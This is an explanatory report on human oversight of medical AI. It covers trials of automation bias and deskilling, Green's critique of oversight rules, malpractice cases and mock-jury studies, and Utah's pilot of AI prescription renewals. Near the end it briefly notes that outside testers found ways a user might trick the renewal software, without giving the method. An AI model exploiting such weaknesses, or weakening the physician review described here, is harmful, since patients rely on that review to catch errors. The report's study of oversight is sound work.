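An explanation might help a doctor find the flaw in a recommendation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step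 version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Neither other format made a statistically significant difference.

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who read the model's step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (25.0 to 30.6 per cent). Those who saw a list of five suggestions did worst, adopting a wrong first suggestion in 63.3 to 80 per cent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't show this clearly.

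Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning step by step, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. Another, which kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong, found no significant benefit, but it left out the cases where the format could matter most.

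In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it above that of students who saw no explanation.

Ashoo points out that a model's explanation is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor could therefore repeat a fluent but wrong explanation as the "reasonable interpretation" the FSMB asks for in its policy.

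Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval (1.4 to 13.9) is consistent with a very small benefit. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other LLMs, so AI systems did part of the checking. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would presumably be green and the physician would get no warning.

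### When clinicians and AI work well together

The best evidence that clinicians can work well with AI comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. It did not lead to more cancers appearing between screening rounds. But the trial did not test AI alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

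Another screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, examined the effect of replacing the first of two readers with AI. The second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one, perhaps because they found it easier to contradict software than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8 per cent compared with 85.0, because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

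In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis of a written case with theirs. The clinicians scored 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 82 per cent when they gave their opinion before the AI, and 85 per cent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. The AI helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they did better with it than it did alone. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the LLM alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points.

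*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination produced gains where the AI did not outperform people.

If this pattern holds in medicine, a doctor's review will add the least where the AI performs best. Writing for Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists, Rattan (2025) also warns in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* that clinicians could become the weak link as AI improves, but he considers them essential for now. Tests on written cases probably overstate the AI's ability, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A doctor at the bedside can notice things that nobody has recorded.

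### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI every day may also become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the live video. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors with this help found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. But in another study, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using AI routinely.

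That is a fall of about a fifth. Sánchez treats it only as a signal, because the study compared the periods before and after AI arrived, and other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. Nobody has established how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

If using AI really does erode a doctor's skills, she becomes less able to check its output and to manage when it fails, as Bawa-Garba had to when the blood-result alerts were down. English law makes no allowance for a trainee's inexperience, so it seems unlikely to excuse a doctor who lost a skill by using a tool her hospital gave her.

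A hospital could maintain its doctors' skills by having them do some procedures without AI. But if the trial's results apply there, the doctors would miss some adenomas in those procedures that the AI would have helped them find.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some require that a person keep discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and give extra weight to the factors the algorithm emphasises.

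He sees a contradiction in asking an agency's staff to correct an algorithm, because the agency usually adopted it for predicting better than they do. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that such rules do harm even when everyone follows them. They reassure the public that a faulty tool is safe and move the blame from the people who chose it to those who operate it. His example is the Detroit police, who arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

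A hospital could similarly refuse to let an AI tool act alone because it makes too many mistakes, then approve it on the condition that a doctor reviews each output. If the doctor catches one error in six, the hospital is letting the tool act almost alone. Green's argument applies to reviewers who try hard as well as to extreme cases like the insurance doctors who reportedly signed denials in about a second.

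In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) objects on doctors' behalf to the same shift of blame, much as Lawton and colleagues did in describing liability sinks. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for claims that a system is safe because a person is somewhere in the process.

Much of Green's evidence concerns judges, police officers and members of the public. He acknowledges one study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the Swedish screening results suggest that people and AI can share some medical tasks better than they can share sentencing. Green supports his claim about false reassurance with examples, but it is hard to test because we would need to know which tools an agency would have rejected without the promise of oversight.

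He does not want to remove people from these decisions, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show, with experiments, that its staff can oversee it. The public would review this evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. For a hospital, this would mean testing whether its own doctors catch known errors in its own software before relying on the doctors as a safeguard.

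### What a workable review needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that oversight can work if someone designs it deliberately. They wrote partly in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. They accept that oversight fails easily, and that a bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They argue that a reviewer must understand enough to see when to step in and have enough control to do so. They also want several layers of review. For example, a radiologist might correct a single report while a developer looks for declining accuracy across thousands. They propose this framework without testing it, but the experiments give some support to its main conditions.

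The reviewer needs information that does not come from the AI, such as the evening's kidney result in Dr A's case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

A clinician also needs time to catch the AI's errors, but time alone is not enough. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. Full review also takes up time that AI is supposed to save, so a hospital probably can't count on both the safety of that review and all of the expected time savings.

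Doctors need real authority to disagree with an AI tool. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it, she must justify her decision in writing and could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right. A hospital could reduce the pressure to accept the flag by asking for written reasons for either decision, or for neither unless the stakes are high.

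Clinicians learn little from reviewing AI outputs if nobody tells them later which ones were wrong. A hospital can collect and share this information. It could also test clinicians regularly on old cases with deliberate errors, so that they stay used to finding mistakes. Planting false advice in the records of current patients would be too dangerous.

Several researchers recommend that clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. The results of a trial by Everett and colleagues are less clear. The order made no significant difference to overall scores, though the trial was too small to detect a modest one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. When they answered first, seeing the AI's answer afterwards improved their score on those parts in 52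 cases and lowered it in 12.

One reason may be that the AI copied the clinicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the clinician gave her diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A better design would have the AI complete its analysis without seeing the clinician's, and would hide the AI's analysis until she had recorded her own. That takes longer, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions that could seriously harm a patient. The record would also show an investigator, and perhaps a jury, what the clinician thought before she saw the AI's analysis.

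## Malpractice claims: an Alabama ruling and experiments with mock juries

Few courts have ruled on an injury that followed a doctor's decision to trust or reject a computer's advice. The Alabama Supreme Court came close in May 2023, in a lawsuit over a computerised heart-screening program. Because rulings are so rare, researchers have given invented malpractice cases to members of the public and asked how they would judge the doctor.

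### A heart screening in Albertville

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, who used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. The judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, available in full on Justia, describes how the program worked.

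1. Clinic staff gave the patient up to 31 tests, including an EKG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.
2. They sent the measurements to Austin, but apparently not the ultrasound images.
3. HeartWise staff entered the measurements into the company's software, which compared them with protocols from the University of Minnesota.
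4. The software produced a report that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed it.
5. A doctor at the clinic read the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with the patient.

Sampson's report listed his ultrasound measurements as within the normal range. Saylor had read the EKG himself and also thought it was normal. According to Sampson's mother, the nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later, Sampson collapsed and died. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

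Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors. The trial judge ruled against her on everything without a trial, and she appealed.

### Why the negligence claim against HeartWise failed

Under the licence, HeartWise processed the reports "to aid physician in patient care", while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets.

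The court read the licence as making HeartWise responsible for entering the data correctly and using accurate protocols, and the doctors responsible for interpreting the scans, making the diagnosis and deciding whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Alicia Sampson had accused HeartWise of failures in the doctors' part of the work. She had neither alleged nor offered evidence that HeartWise entered the data incorrectly or used inaccurate protocols.

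Her own experts did not support her on this point. One of them, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, said he was not criticising HeartWise and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program built for people in their fifties. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the tests badly, but she had not made that claim in her complaint. The court also noted that the errors she described were errors of medical care, which fall under Alabama's malpractice statute, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

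The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes the result to the licence, which was only one of the court's reasons. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, describes *Sampson* as a case in which doctors followed a program's output. That is fair for the ultrasound, which nobody at the clinic had interpreted, but Saylor reached his own view of the EKG.

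The ruling therefore protects developers less than it may seem to. A patient who could prove that the protocols were wrong would be suing HeartWise over something the court regarded as its job. She would need access to the protocols and an expert who could find fault with them, and Lawton and colleagues expect that expense to drive patients towards suing the doctor instead.

HeartWise lost part of the appeal when the court revived the claim that its advertising was fraudulent. A HeartWise brochure said that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The judges found enough evidence that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to have the tests, but did not decide whether the company's claims were false. One justice dissented on the website's influence because Sampson had written on his intake form that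 he had heard about the clinic from his sister. A company that tells doctors its program only assists them may defeat a negligence claim and still face trial for fraud if it tells patients that the program will find what is wrong.

The court also revived the negligence claims against the doctors, but only because the doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. It did not consider whether they should have looked beyond the report.

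### Four versions of one chemotherapy case

Legal scholars had warned that because American law favours standard care, it would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension and other checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

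| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose the patient received | Participants | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 401 | 5.77 | 1.46 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 311 | 3.87 | 1.91 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 360 | 5.09 | 1.74 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 284 | 4.55 | 1.81 |

Participants rated doctors who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it (5.77 against 4.55). The AI's recommendation made the same difference for doctors who gave the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whichever dose the AI recommended, so the AI's support affected these participants' ratings nearly twice as much as following usual medical practice did.

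A doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose scored slightly higher than one who rejected it. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may encourage the use of AI rather than obstruct it.

Hindsight may explain some of this. In these experiments the patient always comes to harm, so whenever a doctor rejects the AI's advice, that advice would have been better for the patient. The experiments leave out doctors who save a patient by rejecting bad advice, because nobody sues them.

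### The same case before German doctors

German malpractice cases have no jury. The judge usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor was at fault. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the chemotherapy story on 248 physicians at four German university hospitals, as well as on 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. Participants answered in 2023 and 2024. The table gives their mean ratings.

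| AI's advice and doctor's response | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The American ratings fell in the same order as in 2020, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Americans may have become less impressed by AI. However, the two studies worded the question differently, and the later one excluded a larger share of its participants, so the drop may reflect little change in public opinion.

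The German physicians were more lenient towards their fictional colleague than either lay group was. They gave her similarly high ratings for accepting standard and nonstandard advice, and the lowest ratings for rejecting standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups took account of both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence that the physicians considered standard care is weak, because its effect on their ratings was not statistically significant in such a small group.

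If court-appointed experts think like these physicians, a German doctor runs little legal risk by following unusual AI advice. But the physicians volunteered out of professional interest, and may have had less court experience than appointed experts.

### The radiologist who disagreed with a correct alarm

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied missed diagnoses instead of treatments in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, the 1,334 participants were American residents aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English. They acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. Each case had five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal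 liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| It missed the bleed too, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

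The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions. When the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

The last row gives the false discovery rate, the share of a tool's alarms that are false. Even a good tool can have a rate of 50 per cent when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 19 of them along with 19 healthy scans. Half of its 38 alarms are then false, although it has classified 98 per cent of the scans correctly.

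Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as "magic", and that the error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. A patient's lawyer could use the same figure against the radiologist. In the brain bleed case, the patient later received a blood thinner, which can be disastrous for someone who is bleeding. A 50% chance of a bleed is a strong reason to look again before giving that drug.

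Either way, the error rate helps a jury understand how seriously the radiologist should have taken the alarm, but it has to come from a similar group of patients. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the same tool would have a false discovery rate of about 15 per cent, so a figure from a developer's brochure could mislead the jury in either direction. The hospital or the developer is most likely to hold the right figure. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that controlled such information but failed to keep or disclose it.

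Radiologists who use these tools seem to trust the alarms far less than the mock jurors did. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who dismissed an alarm could therefore call colleagues to testify that they would have been just as sceptical, but she would still have to explain the alarm to a jury. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could find them years later.

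### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. The study was released as a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, and published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about the brain bleed case, with the AI correctly flagging the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alarm. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the alarm, and found no bleeding either time.

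With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) thought she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) with two readings. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says people were "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase from 52.9 to 74.7 per cent is about 41 per cent.

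The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, with or without the second reading. On the whole, participants did not blame the radiologist more for missing the bleed twice. They may have taken the second reading as a sign of care.

A hospital could adopt double reading for this legal benefit alone, even though the evidence is mixed on whether forming an opinion first improves decisions.

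### The incentive to agree, and to order more tests

A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI alarm gives the patient a strong malpractice case. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan and an anxious week, but is unlikely to sue. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that these biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients and everyone who pays for healthcare bear the cost.

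Doctors call this defensive medicine. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein worries that it will lead to more follow-up scans and exams. Some of these would be worth having. In the example above, checking all 38 alarms would uncover 19 brain bleeds and require 19 unnecessary checks, which most patients would probably accept. But if 95 per cent of the alarms were false, the radiologist would order 19 unnecessary tests for every useful one, and some follow-up tests carry risks.

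The incentive is weaker than the jurors' reactions suggest, because a malpractice claim also requires an injury. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk of liability depends on both how likely the patient is to be harmed and how a jury would react. Suppose a doctor expects an AI's recommendation to harm 10 per cent of patients like hers, and her own plan to harm 5 per cent. Suppose also that juries would blame her for 40 per cent of the injuries if she follows the AI and 60 per cent if she rejects it. Her risk of liability is then 4 per cent with the AI's plan and 3 per cent with her own, so rejecting the advice is better for both her and the patient.

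This works only if she is confident in her estimates. When she is unsure which plan is safer, the jury's likely reaction may well lead her to follow the AI, even if she would otherwise have trusted her own judgement. She also has to consider cases where the AI recommends standard care for a patient who needs something else. Rejecting such advice produced the lowest rating in all four groups that read the chemotherapy story.

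The same results are somewhat reassuring for Dr A, who accepted the dose her software proposed. But she hadn't opened the tab with a kidney result that contradicted the AI. The fictional doctors in the experiments had no such result to check, and a jury would probably care more about her missing it than about the software's support for the dose.

### From a short story to a verdict

These experiments are better at showing what shifts people's judgement than at predicting how often doctors would lose in court. In the brain bleed case, more than half of the participants sided with the patient even when AI played no part. The result might have been different in a real trial, where jurors would hear expert witnesses from both sides, see the scan, and watch the radiologist explain herself.

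Showing jurors the scan might hurt a radiologist's defense. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the specialist who missed it. An AI's alert may add to this effect, because it shows that the system detected the abnormality at the time.

Jurors also decide together, while the participants answered alone. Deliberation might correct a few people's misunderstandings, but it could also magnify a modest difference of opinion. If juries of 12 were drawn from a public in which 72.9 per cent favoured the patient, about 92 per cent of juries would start with at least seven jurors on the patient's side. If only half of the public favoured the patient, about 39 per cent would. If the early majority usually prevails, a 23-point gap in individual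 opinion could become a gap of more than 50 points in verdicts.

Researchers can also exclude participants who fail an attention check, whereas a court has to accept jurors who stop paying attention. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants. In the 2020 experiment, though, the results held when the researchers put the excluded participants back in.

The invented lawsuits each had only one defendant, while Alicia Sampson sued a company, a clinic and two doctors. With several defendants, jurors might spread the blame. But Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently consider doctors more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it, or regulators. Lawton and colleagues' idea of a liability sink would predict this.

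Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but the experiments may still matter because lawyers base their settlement offers on what they think a jury would do. If insurers believe that doctors lose cases when they have dismissed an AI alarm, they may pay more to settle such claims and press hospitals to discourage doctors from dismissing alarms, whether or not real juries behave this way. In England, judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury, so laypeople's reactions are much less useful for predicting outcomes there.

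### Whether a doctor must defer to a more accurate machine

Jurors may punish a doctor for disagreeing with an AI system even if the law does not require her to follow it. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use in some fields. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, quotes that prediction and argues that under English law an AI system's greater average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to use it or follow its advice.

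Berz starts from the standard in negligence law, which is whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added to the *Bolam* test a requirement that the medical opinion supporting a doctor have a logical basis. A court could therefore reject the profession's habit of ignoring a tool if the evidence for the tool became overwhelming. Berz thinks a tool's average accuracy rarely settles a case on its own, because the court has to judge one doctor's treatment of one patient.

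Suppose an AI tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, an average doctor 80 per cent and a leading specialist 95 per cent. Suppose also that the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. The AI would then be right in about 69 per cent of its disagreements with the average doctor, but only about 32 per cent of its disagreements with the specialist. A duty to defer to the AI would therefore help the average doctor's patients but harm the specialist's. Berz notes that AI systems rarely come with figures that would let a court make this comparison.

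A tool can also work well on average but badly for some groups, such as patients with rare conditions or from minorities that were scarce in the training data. If doctors had to follow the tool, care would get worse for these patients while improving for everyone else.

One objection is that medicine already relies on averages. A doctor prescribes a drug because it helped most patients in a trial, and would need a good reason to refuse it to someone who fits the trial's criteria. Doctors may also overestimate their own skill, and most are not leading specialists. Berz replies that a drug must meet clear standards of safety and efficacy before a doctor can prescribe it, whereas approval of an AI device gives much less assurance. This is a good answer for now, but it will weaken if regulators start to test AI as thoroughly as drugs.

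Berz accepts that doctors could have a duty to use an AI tool once it has regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England. Doctors must also have enough information about the tool's purpose, data and limits to judge when it is suitable. A doctor who then refused to use it would have to give a reason beyond general unease.

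Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if she can understand in clinical terms why the tool made it. This condition is harder to defend, because doctors act on laboratory results they could not explain, and experiments give mixed evidence on whether explanations help them catch an AI's mistakes. Under it, a thoroughly tested tool that nobody could interpret would never create a duty to follow it, however many lives it saved. Without the condition, though, a doctor could be negligent for rejecting advice she had no means of questioning.

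A duty to consider the AI's advice is easier to justify than a duty to obey it. Berz expects a reasonable clinician to at least consider a confident recommendation from a validated tool. After an alarm, a radiologist could do this by re-examining the flagged area of the scan and recording why she still saw no bleed. Even if she was wrong, she would have a stronger defense in court than a radiologist who just closed the alert.

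Doctors who agree with a tool also have duties. Berz thinks it would normally be reasonable to rely on a system that NICE has endorsed, provided the doctor considers its stated limits and the individual patient. According to Salloum's evidence, the Albertville clinic made its mistake before the software processed any results, when it chose a program meant for people in their fifties to check a 29-year-old man's heart.

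## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

In every case so far, a health professional made the decision or at least signed it. Utah is testing software that may eventually renew prescriptions before any physician looks at the request. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for companies that want to try AI, announced the trial in January 2026. Its partner is Doctronic, a New York start-up that offers a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

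### What the software may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement in October 2025, although the state published it under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It lists 192 drugs that the software may renew, mostly for long-term conditions, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. The software may not renew controlled drugs, start a new drug or change a dose.

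1. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks her pharmacy records through Surescripts, a prescription data network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and blood tests.
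5. If her answers fit the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise a physician takes over.
6. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not her test results. Dr A's software had access to the latest kidney result and did not use it, whereas Doctronic's might never receive such a result unless the patient mentioned it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to medical records compulsory. It preferred to have Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record why they declined.

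It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with little information, and that a strict rule would shut out patients who have no regular doctor. But it conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

### When a physician looks at a renewal

The agreement divides the trial into three phases. A physician also handles any case that the software passes on.

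| Phase | When a physician reviews a renewal | Original length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Always, but after it has gone to the pharmacy | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | Only if it falls within a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent | Rest of the trial |

In the results the state has published, every renewal went to a physician first, but some news reports described the later phases as if they had already begun. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported renewals "without physician involvement", and *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that a chatbot was renewing prescriptions without a doctor.

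The accounts also differ on when that first review stops. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold used to be 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs now has its own threshold of 250, and the office must approve every move to phase two. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reached phase two.

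Suppose that in phase three the software makes 10,000 renewals a month and 100 of them are wrong. The sample would contain about five to ten of those errors. That might be enough to reveal a recurring fault, but no physician would review the other 90 or so unless a patient or pharmacist reported a problem.

### The waivers and the conditions

State and federal laws do not technically allow software to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

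Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the one that requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, though Doctronic promised to log every decision for review. And the division agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician for unprofessional conduct if she is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other health providers.

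In its FAQ, the office nevertheless assures patients that a named physician is responsible for each renewal and that physician licensing standards are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the waiver, which gives the most protection to physicians with the least involvement. A physician who carelessly approves a renewal in phase one has arguably done more than lend her name, so the division could probably still discipline her.

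Patients keep their right to sue. The signed agreement contains no insurance clause, but the FAQ states that companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that Doctronic had bought a policy.

In its terms of service, however, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office wanted the first provision deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the trial.

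Doctronic must report every month on how many renewals its software approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows about. It must also submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

### Five months of results

Utah has released results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The results per 1,000 requests are as follows.

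| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a test result | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Thought the referral too cautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals are the most worrying, because in phase two the pharmacy would already have them by the time a physician asked for more information. Some of them may have been safe. According to the state's slides, physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements carried only mild risk.

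But the agreement rate doesn't measure how many mistakes the software and the physicians both missed. The physicians relied on information the software had gathered, and in experiments even doctors trained in AI often follow its bad advice. For newer trials in which AI starts treatment, the office requires at least 95 per cent agreement before physicians stop approving each prescription in advance. Doctronic's original agreement set no such minimum, and its software reached 91 per cent on the renewals it recommended.

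About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found ways a user might deliberately trick the system.

### The medical board asks the state to stop

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without this judgement patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

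The drug list offers some support for this. It includes enalapril, the regular heart medicine that Bawa-Garba left off Jack Adcock's chart. A familiar prescription can become dangerous when the patient's condition changes. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash at a renewal, and a clinician then works out whether the drug caused it.

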